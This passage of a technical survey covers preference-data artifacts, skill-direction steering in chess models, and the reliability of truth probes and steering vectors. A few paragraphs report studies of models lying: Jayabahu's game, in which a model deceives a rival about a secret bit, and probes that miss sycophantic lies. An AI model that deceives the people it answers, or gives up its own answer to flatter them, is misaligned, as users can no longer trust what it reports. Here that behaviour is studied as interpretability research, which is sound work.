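Length can be a far stronger clue. In one dataset that Curci and colleagues built, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs. The two sets of figures come from different models and questions, and checking only final answers misses better reasoning that reaches the same result. Even so, a student model learning to tell chosen answers from rejected ones would probably learn to use length before correctness.

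### Why more data from the same pair doesn't help

A small model sometimes gives a better answer than a large one by luck. These accidents mislabel individual pairs, but their effects vary and tend to cancel out in a large dataset. Consistent differences in style remain however many pairs are added. If one model uses headers in 70% of its answers and the other in 20%, those rates will be about the same in a million pairs as in a thousand, and the extra pairs only make the shortcut of preferring headers easier to learn.

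Several weak markers can also add up to a strong one. If three independent markers each appear in 70% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, picking the answer with more markers identifies the chosen one about 90% of the time.

Averages over a whole dataset can hide style markers that predict the label within each subject. Suppose the large model uses headers in 80% of its answers to mathematics questions and the small one in 20%, while the rates are reversed for programming questions. With equal numbers of both, each model uses headers in half of its answers, and the formula gives an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. But the student's input also includes the question. Within each subject, headers predict the label 80% of the time, so the student can learn to add them in mathematics and leave them out in programming. Someone checking a dataset for artifacts should therefore apply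 the formula to each subject separately.

### Single pairs compared with many models and a judge

To measure the damage, Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The data contained answers from many models, ranked by a language-model judge. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen. They then used DPO to train OLMo2-1B-SFT, the version of the model before preference training, on the new data. The last column of the table shows the change in its average score on four tests: two of mathematics, one of common misconceptions, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit.

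| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference in length (characters) | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55.3% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 43.8% | −8 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87.0% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 47.7% | 0 | −0.88 |

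The five single pairs lowered the score by an average of 0.14 points. The original data did far better with the same prompts, so the difference must come from the answers or their ranking. Length bias alone can't explain it, because the OLMo 2 pairs have almost none and did no better than the others.

The result also held for six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on a wider set of seven tests. The original data improved all six, by 2.2 points on average. Answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B improved three and made three worse, for an average change of −0.4 points.

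Single-pair data was also harder to train on, and it often made students much worse at ordinary learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Curci and colleagues therefore also tried rates as low as a tenth of the smallest one they used with the original data. Some of the changes near zero may come from students that training hardly changed.

### What formatting alone gives away

To test how much an answer's formatting reveals about which model wrote it, Curci and colleagues reduced answers to GSM8K word problems to 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists, boxed answers and the number of mathematical symbols. They left out length. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones by these features alone.

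The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one. Chance is 50%. The classifier reached 83% on an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length bias and 100% on another pair, included to show how extreme the problem can become. For a single marker, AUROC equals the accuracy in the formula, so one marker would reach 83% if it appeared in, for example, 80% of chosen answers and 14% of rejected ones.

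Some of these features may be part of the task's required answer format. Curci and colleagues reply that a required marker would appear in both answers and so couldn't distinguish them. That holds only if both models follow the format. A small model may leave its final answer unmarked because it is worse at following instructions, in which case the marker partly reflects skill.

The training curves support the classifier result. Reward accuracy measures how often the student, during DPO, has raised the probability of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. It was about 27% higher for students trained on the single-pair data than for those trained on the other kind. Their test scores didn't improve to match, so whatever they had learned to recognise was of little use on the tests.

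Noise in the judge's labels could explain part of this difference. The judge is inconsistent, so nobody can learn to predict its labels perfectly, whereas always preferring the larger model is a consistent rule. Removing the markers from the answers and training again would settle the question, but Curci and colleagues consider this impractical because the markers differ between subjects and nobody can list them all in advance. They tested a prediction of their theory instead.

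### Mixing answers from more models

If the markers come from the habits of two particular models, drawing answers from more models should weaken them. The model that wrote the chosen answer will then use headers more often than the other model in some pairs and less often in others, and the accuracy formula will contain the average of these differences. If the difference is 50 percentage points more in half of the pairs and 50 points less in the other half, the average is zero and headers no longer predict the label.

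To test this without a judge, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on mathematics, programming and instruction-following tests. For each prompt, they drew two tiers and one model from each, and marked the answer from the higher tier as chosen. They also tried a pool of seven models, taken from the eight in the earlier pairs. The table shows the change in each student's average score across seven tests.

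| Student | Single pairs, on average | Pool of seven models | Pool of nine models | Original data with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The pool of nine beats the single pairs for three of the four students, but almost all of its advantage comes from IFEval. On the other six tests, the average change across the four students is +0.1 points with the pool, +0.2 with single pairs and +1.4 with the original data. IFEval was also one of the tests that determined the tiers, so the chosen answers came from models that are good at following instructions. This could explain the gain without any effect of diversity.

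The pools may also have preserved much of the shortcut. Top-tier models wrote only chosen answers, and bottom-tier models wrote only rejected ones. Only three of the nine models wrote both kinds, and in the pool of seven none did. A student could still predict every label by recognising which model wrote each answer, although it would have more models to learn. A judge breaks this link because the model it prefers varies from prompt to prompt.

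Sun and colleagues found a similar result using pairs in which the larger of two models from the same family is always preferred. A student trained on pairs from three families at once averaged 74.9 on four reasoning tests, while students trained on one family at a time averaged 75.1.

### An artifact that comes with skill

Mixing models can remove only habits that are unrelated to skill. If stronger models generally write longer answers, the chosen answers will be longer on average no matter how many models contribute. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this exception and leave it to future work. It matters a great deal for extrapolation from novices to experts, because artifacts of expertise are habits that correlate with skill.

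A larger pool of models would help little under their system of tiers. Suppose top-tier models use headers in 70% of their answers, middle-tier models in 45% and bottom-tier models in 20%, and that each pairing of two different tiers is equally common. Two-thirds of the chosen answers come from the top tier and the rest from the middle tier, so 62% of chosen answers have headers, compared with 28% of rejected ones. Headers then predict the label correctly for 67% of answers, compared with 75% if the top tier always faced the bottom one. Adding more models to each tier wouldn't change the 67% figure.

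The small improvement is also misleading. If the three tiers are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, the gap in correctness falls from 20 points to about 13. The gaps in headers and correctness have then both shrunk by a third, so headers are as strong a clue relative to correctness as before.

A judge may not solve the problem either. In the original OLMo 2 data, the chosen answer is still longer in 55% of pairs. The judge may favor long answers, or better answers may be somewhat longer, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

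Human experts share habits in the same way. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, the top forecasters as a group wrote much longer rationales than untrained people. Collecting answers from many doctors instead of one would remove a single doctor's favourite phrases from the gap, but not the terminology that doctors generally use and patients don't.

### Pairs with a single author

Another way to remove an author's habits is to have one model write both answers. Lee and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, where they trained a student on pairs of mathematics solutions in all four combinations of right and wrong.

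Every combination raised the student's mathematics score a little, and preferring one wrong solution to another helped least. On science and theorem questions, which the training didn't cover, the order was slightly different:

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Score on science and theorem questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.26% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09% |
| Right | Right | 56.72% |
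| Wrong | Right | 56.63% |

The two best results both had a wrong solution on the rejected side. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning carries over to new subjects better than learning to imitate good reasoning. This interpretation is tentative because the differences are at most 0.63 points. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing saved version of the student from each run, which makes a small improvement more likely in all four cases.

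The experiment shows that preference training can help when the label reveals nothing about the author. But the pairs may still contain artifacts. A model's wrong solutions may differ in style from its right ones, for example by being longer, and a model trained on the pairs would learn that difference too.

Lee and colleagues also had success when one model wrote the chosen solutions and another wrote the rejected ones. In one series, a 3-billion-parameter model called s1 wrote every rejected solution, while the model writing the chosen ones ranged from the 7-billion-parameter s1 to a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. As the model writing the chosen solutions became more capable, the student's mathematics score changed little, but its science and programming scores rose. A judge scored the solutions from 1 to 5 for how well each step followed from the one before, and the lead of the chosen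 solutions over the rejected ones grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points. Some pairs combined models from different families, whose habits one would expect to differ most, and these pairs still helped.

Work by Lee and colleagues also suggests a possible remedy. Each model's habits are much the same in every pair, but the difference in quality varies, so keeping only the pairs with the largest difference in quality should increase the share of the gap that comes from skill. When they trained the student on only the 5,000 of 16,500 pairs with the largest difference in step-by-step coherence, it did about as well as with the full set. The remedy depends on a judge that scores coherence without rewarding the habits themselves.

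### Why other single pairs worked

The poor results of Curci and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the earlier success of training on a weak model's answers over a weaker model's. Geng and colleagues tried this on a larger relative of the same student, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. The model's average score on the same four skills (mathematics, word problems, misconceptions and instruction following) rose by 6.1 points, compared with 7.0 for the original judged data. For the 1-billion-parameter student, the corresponding changes were −0.1 and +4.8. The tests differ in some details, but not enough to explain the difference in results.

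One possible reason is that the rejected answers were too good for the smaller student. In both OLMo 2 pairs, they came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the student. It solves 67.5% of the GSM8K problems, compared with the student's 51.9%. Training the student to avoid these answers may push it away from its own improved version. Geng and colleagues suspected something similar when their largest Qwen models made a student worse. This explanation would also fit the Gemma pair, whose rejected answers came from a still stronger model, and the only two pairs that helped, whose rejected answers came from models smaller than the student. But the pattern doesn't hold for every student, since two of the four others that trained on all five pairs gained most from OLMo 2 32B over 1B.

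The two groups also treated answers that reached the length limit differently. Geng and colleagues seem to have kept answers in which a small model repeated itself up to the limit. In their pairs preferring Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 0.5B, the rejected answers averaged 1,318 tokens and the chosen ones 777. These pairs could teach a model to avoid endless repetition, which is a real improvement. Curci and colleagues discarded every answer that hit the limit, so their pairs couldn't teach this. In their Qwen and Gemma pairs, by contrast, the chosen answers tended to be longer than the rejected ones. We can only guess whether either difference matters until someone trains on both versions of the same data.

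Running the formatting classifier on the pairs that worked would take little compute. If it distinguished the two authors in each pair just as easily, style markers alone couldn't explain why the other pairs failed.

All seven pairs in Sun and colleagues' main experiments improved the student's average score, by between 0.2 and 4.7 points. They also tested a pair from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to answer questions by searching. Preferring the 7-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter one lowered the student's score on multi-step search questions by 1.3 points. A pair from another family of search models, SSRL, failed in a similar way.

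ZeroSearch trains models with a language model that imitates a search engine and gradually makes the task harder. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two models adapted differently because they were trained with different imitations at different levels of difficulty. The larger model would then not be a better version of the smaller one. Similarly, subtracting one damaged image generator from another failed when the two were damaged in different ways. The drop could also be due to chance, since scores on the same test varied by about three points when Sun and colleagues trained their main method with three random seeds.

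## Adding a skill direction to a chess model

In most of the language-model experiments, nobody could tell how much of the gap was skill and how much was style. Chess makes this easier to measure because players have ratings, which identify the experts, and every game has a result. A direction that only exaggerates strong players' habits shouldn't help the model win more games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extracted a skill direction from a chess model's activations and tested it in play.

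### Subtracting weak players' games from strong players' games

Karvonen trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from Lichess, an online chess site. The models read the moves as text and learned to predict the next character. They received neither the rules of chess nor the players' ratings, but strong and weak players continue a game differently, so estimating the players' strength helps with the prediction. A simple classifier using the 16-layer model's activations distinguished players rated above 2050 from those rated below 1550 with 90.5% accuracy. The same method reached 69.3% on an untrained network, so some of that accuracy doesn't depend on what the model learned about chess.

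Karvonen then built the skill direction by the same kind of subtraction that researchers use to look for truth directions in language models:

1. Run the model on 2,000 games by high-rated players and record its activations between turns 25 and 35.
2. Do the same for 2,000 games by low-rated players.
3. Average each set and subtract the low-rated average from the high-rated one.
4. While the model plays, add a multiple of this difference to its activations at every character.

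new activations = activations + α (high-rated average − low-rated average)

A negative multiplier α pushes the model towards weak play. This multiplier isn't the same as w − 1, because the push starts from the model's current activations, which may be closer to the novice average or to the expert average.

The models played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, at its weakest level (level 0, rated about 1300). The table shows their win rates over 5,000 games per setting, counting a draw as half a win.

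| Model and starting position | No push | Push towards high skill | Push towards low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The standard Elo formula converts a win rate s into a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)). By this measure, the push towards high skill raised the 16-layer model's rating by about 23 points in games from the normal starting position and by about 232 in games that began after random moves. The push towards low skill reduced it by about 490 points from the normal starting position, although Karvonen applied that push to 15 layers instead of 5. With 5,000 games per setting, chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point gain. But Karvonen reports the best of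 several settings, which makes a small gain look larger.

Pushes that were too large made the models produce illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen used only pushes that kept more than 98% of moves legal.

### Restoring ability the model already had

The gain is probably large after random moves because the model treats such positions as coming from weak players' games. It learned to predict what the players in a given game will do next, and players who have just made 20 senseless moves will probably make another. Karvonen ran the skill classifier on 4,000 games with random openings, and it labeled 99.4% of them as low-skill.

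In terms of the extrapolation formula, the model probably starts these games near w = 0, and adding the skill direction moves it back towards w = 1, which only requires imitating an expert. This recovers about half of the win rate that the 16-layer model loses because of the random start.

When games begin from the normal starting position, the model has less suppressed ability to restore. Karvonen suggests that it can't improve much because its training games have an average rating of 1690, above its own level. The model is already trained to predict the moves of players stronger than itself, and it plays worse than they do because it can't compute what they would play. A signal to imitate even stronger players doesn't give it that ability.

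This explanation depends on how strong the model is. Its win rate against Stockfish implies a rating of about 1440. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) measured a similarly sized chess model of Karvonen's at 1873, using a stronger Stockfish setting and always playing the most probable legal move. Neither scale matches Lichess ratings exactly, so we can't be certain that the model plays below the average of its training games. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that the model outplays the strong players whose games were used to find the direction.

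The higher win rates show that the direction contains skill, but it may contain other things too. By turn 25, strong players' games have probably reached different kinds of positions from weak players' games, and the subtraction would include that difference. Comparing strong and weak play in identical positions would remove it.

### Knowledge that survives a low rating

Jiao and colleagues made that comparison with Maia-2, the model that blunders with a low rating tag and plays the best move with a high one. They first tested whether a low tag removes knowledge from the model's activations. For 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they trained simple classifiers to detect from the activations whether the concept was present on the board. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the tag. They could still detect a threat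 when Maia-2 played a move that failed to address it.

They then retrained only the output head, the final layer, which turns activations into move probabilities and contains 8.2% of the model's parameters. They trained a separate head for each of 71 concepts. In another experiment, they left all the weights unchanged and amplified internal features associated with each concept, which is closer to adding a skill direction. The table shows how often the model chose the best move.

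| Rating tag | Original model | Amplified features | Retrained output head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Both methods help most where the tag had suppressed the most ability. Amplifying features adds 28.3 points at the lowest ratings and 1.3 at the highest shown, a contrast similar to the one between Karvonen's random and normal starts. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised the lowest figure only to 16.3%, so the choice of direction matters.

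A head trained only on activations from the highest rating tag still reached 80.0% at the lowest ratings. The low-rated activations must therefore contain most of the information needed to find the move, in a form that head can use.

The experiment can't show whether a model can exceed its expert, because the correct answers in training were moves that Maia-2 already finds with its highest tag. Retraining also didn't improve play in general. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained heads did worse on average than the original head in every rating band except the lowest.

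The equivalent with human labelers is a model that can produce the right answer but gives a novice's answer because the question looks like one that novices ask. Pushing the model towards expert answers could correct this without giving it any new knowledge. The push would also look like a success in any test that compared the model's answers only with those it gives without the push.

### Ratings above the training range

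Testing whether a skill direction can produce play stronger than the expert's requires setting the rating higher than the training data supports. A literature search in December 2026 found several studies that came close, but none that did this and compared the model's game results with its results at ratings inside the range.

The effect of the rating tag seems to weaken before the top of the range. Litman measured how deep in Maia-3 the computation behind a move happens. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, raising the tag from 700 to 800 moved this depth by 0.169 layers, while raising it from 2400 to 2500 moved it by only 0.013. The other three pieces tested also shifted much less at the top than at the bottom. Equal steps along the line between the weak and strong vectors therefore don't produce equal changes in the network, although depth isn't a measure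 of skill.

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, raised Maia-3's rating tag from 2400 to 3200 in three positions. The model's developers had balanced the training data across 100-point rating bands, but all games above 2600 shared one band, so the model had little basis for distinguishing 2700 from 3200. Its predictions shifted slightly in an opening and an endgame, but in a middlegame position the probability of its top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27, a change Carlson considers too large for the training data to support. Carlson didn't test whether the moves that gained probability were better.

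Carlson compared Maia-3's predictions with the moves of real players at these ratings. Matilda, built for this purpose, adjusts Maia-3's predictions using a record of each player's habits and Stockfish's analysis of 16 candidate moves.

| Players' rating | Moves predicted by Maia-3 | Moves predicted by Matilda |
|---|---|---|
| 2700–2800 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| 2800–2900 | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 59.8% | 64.1% |
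| Above 3000 | 61.1% | 68.4% |

To find the source of the improvement, Carlson trained smaller versions with and without Stockfish's analysis. Extra games by strong players reduced the prediction error by only about 0.5%. For players above 3000, adding the analysis reduced it by a further 9.6%. The analysis helped most in positions where Maia-3's preferred move loses to a specific reply and the human avoided that move.

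This suggests that a very high tag makes Maia-3 imitate strong players' habits without the calculation those players use to check them. The best players look ahead through possible replies, but Maia-3 predicts in a single pass, and moving further along the rating line doesn't add a search.

The highest tags may not represent human experts. Between 76% and 98% of the games Carlson first collected at ratings above 3000 came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. If Maia-3's training data included such accounts, its predictions for a 3200-rated player partly reflect how engines play.

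Badanin measured Maia-3's playing strength at only one rating setting, 2800 for both players, and the model reached 2271 on Stockfish's scale. That scale differs from Lichess ratings, so the gap doesn't directly measure how far the model falls short. Without results at 2400 or 2600, we can't tell whether the 2800 setting helped.

In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) steered a strong chess network with written prompts containing a rating, while keeping the network's own weights fixed. They varied the rating from 0 to 3400, although the training data contained no players below 600. The predicted moves mostly changed smoothly, but at ratings far below 600 the model partly went back to stronger moves. Siu and Istead think the strong network's original behavior was returning where the prompts had too few weak games to learn from.

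Developers can also try to make a chess model stronger than its teachers without using a skill direction. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes training a network on the outcomes of its games to try to surpass the search program it had learned to imitate. This training rewards moves that lead to wins, including moves that no expert in the training data would have played.

### Exaggerating a style instead of a skill

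Badanin's own model, CHSM8, plays in a style set by a written description, such as "trade queens as early as possible". Badanin applied the extrapolation formula with style as the direction, to strengthen the effect of these descriptions, and measured how the model then played.

Extrapolation strengthened the habits requested in a description, even when the model lost more games as a result. One description was an instruction to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material. Without extrapolation, it lowered the model's rating by 41 points compared with playing without a description. The drop grew to 209 points at w = 1.5 and 417 at w = 3. Another description was a request for aggressive pawn moves, whose share of all moves rose from 29% without extrapolation to 36.5% at w = 3.

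Some of that loss is expected, because the model was deliberately instructed to sacrifice material. But players who sacrificed material in the human training games won 53.8% of their games, so sacrificing wasn't associated with losing in the data. The model copied the sacrifices without being able to calculate when they work, and they failed against an accurate engine.

Badanin also prompted CHSM8 for strong or weak play. Before preference training, neither "play like an 800 rated player" nor "play badly on purpose" measurably changed its strength. Every player with a description in the training data was rated at least 2200, so the data never paired those words with weak play. But a prompt describing specific bad habits, "move instantly without thinking and ignore every threat", lowered its rating from 1794 to 1605. A label such as "expert" or "novice" gives a model a skill direction only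 if its training data contain both kinds of player.

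## How to tell a truth-tracking direction from an artifact direction

In chess, game results show whether pushing a model towards expert play made it stronger. Many questions have no such outside check. If the only data are answers labeled "expert" or "novice", an artifact such as style can explain the labels as well as correctness does.

### When two explanations fit the same labels

Suppose every expert answer in a dataset is correct and long, and every novice answer is wrong and short. Labeling the answers by expertise, correctness, or length would produce the same two groups, so training would produce the same direction with any of these labels. Neither this data nor more of the same kind could show whether that direction tracks correctness or length. Telling them apart requires either examples where the two don't go together, such as short correct answers, or an assumption about correctness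 that doesn't also hold for length.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this situation perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. A language model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect the secret bit. The true bit and the answer the game requires are identical with an ally and opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either.

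In a model trained to play the game, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, where 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the information was still there. Mistaking the ally-trained probe for a truth probe could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The probe trained on both kinds also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

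Real datasets are rarely this extreme, but they can come close. If length correctly predicts correctness in all but 2% of answers, a direction that tracks only length still fits 98% of the labels. Labeling mistakes could easily hide the evidence against that direction, which is all in the other 2%.

### Truth directions inside language models

Researchers looking for a "truth direction" in a model's activations face the same problem, with true and false statements in place of experts and novices. They usually run the model on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false counterparts, then train a probe to separate the two groups and use the probe's weights as the direction.

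*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tried to replace the labels with an assumption about truth. Its method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After removing the average difference between "yes" texts and "no" texts, it looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two texts, p_yes and p_no, make this quantity small:

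loss = [p_yes − (1 − p_no)]² + [min(p_yes, p_no)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises a probe that gives both texts 0.5. The paper argued that truth is one of the few features in a model that satisfy these conditions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency conditions of contrast-consistent search. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. A probe that gives p_yes = 1 and p_no = 0 for "Banana", and the reverse for "Shed", has zero loss. With these words added, contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at judging whether reviews were positive, and often sorted them by the random word. When the prompts instead included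 the opinion of Alice, a supposed expert, the methods predicted her opinion.

Later unsupervised methods also depend on which features stand out to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its method on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no basis for connecting the sun with quality, and the method did no better than guessing.

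Labeled examples remove some of this ambiguity, but the direction may still depend on which examples the researchers chose. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them, so there was a general direction that the probes trained on a single kind of truth had not found.

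Negation can reverse how a direction ranks true and false statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes ranked true and false negated statements almost perfectly in reverse. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would behave this way, since a match makes a plain statement true and its negation false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

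Evidence is mixed on whether a direction still works when the wording changes. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an honesty direction scored at least 0.9997 on questions worded like those used to find it, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much smaller drop, to 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions. However, its paraphrases mostly added an opening such as "Simply put", a far milder change than rewording the whole text.

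Retraining the probe doesn't fully solve the problem. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order and translation, then trained new probes on the altered versions. Across ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text grew less like ordinary training data. This happened even on questions the model answered correctly in their usual form.

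### Detecting correctness without being able to increase it

Extrapolation needs a direction that makes answers more correct, which a direction that predicts correctness may not do. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle that involves combining six numbers to reach a target, with the model writing out its search as it goes. By the end of the search, a probe could predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94.

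They then pushed the model along directions found in three ways, one of which directly optimised the probability of a correct answer. The model's activations contained plenty of information about correctness, but none of the three gave a consistent improvement. When they pushed on the model's attention heads, the best results were five answers corrected and three or four spoiled, out of 256 puzzles. The pushes did change the length of the searches and how often the model backtracked. The model is tiny, so larger ones may behave differently.

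Ying and colleagues found a similar split in an 8-billion-parameter model. They measured how much higher a log-probability it assigned to correct answers than to wrong ones on factual questions. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth increased that gap by 0.05 on average, while pushing along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The improvements came mostly on questions where the model already gave the right answer a higher probability. The pushes rarely changed wrong answers into right ones, which is necessary to surpass an expert.

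### Sweeping w on questions with verified answers

The most direct test of a direction is therefore to push along it and grade the results:

1. Choose questions with verified answers that played no part in finding the direction, including some that experts get wrong.
2. Generate answers at w = 0, w = 1 and several values above 1.
3. At each w, record the share of correct answers, along with their length, jargon and hedging.
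4. Repeat the sweep with random directions of the same size, since any large disturbance can change a model's answers.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) used a sweep like this to test a direction that makes models rely more on the information in their prompt. The score rose from 0.467 without a push to 0.584 at a strength of 30, then fell to 0.562 at 40. Random directions stayed at 0.453, so the gain was specific to the chosen direction. But the push failed a check for side effects at 30, and the largest strength to pass every check was 20, so choosing the strength by the main score alone would have made the push too strong.

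Hedging needs its own measurement because a model can avoid false statements by saying very little. *IDEEA* (2026) therefore multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. If a push raises the share of true answers from 60% to 75% but lowers the share of informative ones from 90% to 60%, the product falls from 0.54 to 0.45. Recording hedges separately for right and wrong answers would also show whether the model still hedges more when its answer is doubtful.

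Two invented models show that a rising accuracy curve can mislead. In both, novices are right 64% of the time and experts 70%. Novices use jargon in 20% of answers and experts in 50%. Length and hedging also differ between the groups but are unrelated to correctness.

In the style-driven model, answers with jargon are right 80% of the time and plain answers 60%, whoever wrote them. Experts do better only because they give more answers of the jargon kind. In the skill-driven model, jargon is unrelated to correctness, and experts are right more often in either style. Applying the extrapolation formula gives:

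| w | Mean length (words) | Answers with jargon | Hedged answers | Correct, style-driven model | Correct, skill-driven model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% | 10% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 50% | 30% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 80% | 62% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| 3 | 500 | 94% | 86% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 700 | over 99% | 99% | 79.9% | 87.4% |

At w = 2, the style-driven model looks slightly better, and it would take tens of thousands of questions to distinguish the two models by accuracy alone. At larger w, its accuracy levels off just below 80%, because pushing towards jargon can make the model choose jargon answers more often but can't make those answers more likely to be correct. Real skill also has limits, so levelling off doesn't prove that a direction is an artifact.

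A better check is to grade answers with and without jargon separately. In the style-driven model, the two groups stay at 80% and 60% for every w. In the skill-driven model, both groups improve from 70% at w = 1 to 80.1% at w = 3. This check works only for features that someone thought to record.

### Questions that would expose the artifact

A sweep can also mislead if the artifact happens to favour the right answer on every test question. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, tested a small Llama model on classifying whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. They subtracted its average activations on failures from those on successes and added the difference to the model's activations, which raised accuracy on contradictions from 0% to 100%.

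When Yuan and Vlachos applied the same push to questions where the statement does follow, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model started calling valid inferences contradictions. In the examples used to find the direction, success and failure had coincided almost perfectly with which of the two labels the model chose, so the direction reflected a preference for one label. They recommend testing any such direction on related questions that use the same answer labels and that the model already answers well.

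Another way to separate meaning from label is to change how the answers are written. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found directions using multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with the options lettered A, B and C. They kept each direction fixed and reassigned the letters. With the original letters, pushing the model along a direction raised the log-probability of the intended answer by 4.63 relative to the answer it was contrasted with. When A, B and C instead stood for expected, taboo and normal, the relative log-probability of the intended meaning fell by 0.33, while the letter that had originally stood for it still gained 3.00. On another dataset, about good and bad actions, the directions mostly followed the meaning, so each new task needs its own check.

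A larger push can also change answers in a different way than a smaller one. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) generates answers at weak, intermediate and strong settings and has a language model name the most prominent new concept at each. If a push adds detail at w = 1.5 but mostly technical terms at w = 3, results at the smaller value are a poor guide to the larger one. But seeing the same kind of change at every setting is only weak evidence that a direction tracks truth, because a pure jargon direction would add jargon at every setting.

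### Matching pairs for style or correctness

The next test finds the direction again from a restricted set of expert-novice pairs. Style-matched pairs contain two answers with similar length, jargon and hedging, whatever their correctness. Correctness-matched pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones, whatever their style. Applied to the two invented models at w = 3, the directions from these pairs give clearly different results:

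| Pairs used to find the direction | Style-driven model: correct | Style-driven model: jargon | Skill-driven model: correct | Skill-driven model: jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.8% | 94% | 80.1% | 94% |
| Style-matched | 70.0% | 50% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Correctness-matched | 78.8% | 94% | 70.0% | 94% |

Matching for style removes the style-driven model's entire gain and leaves the skill-driven model's gain intact, while matching for correctness does the opposite. The style-matched set should not be built only from pairs in which the expert is right and the novice is wrong, because the answer key would then determine the direction, and a good result would no longer show that the difference between experts and novices contains skill.

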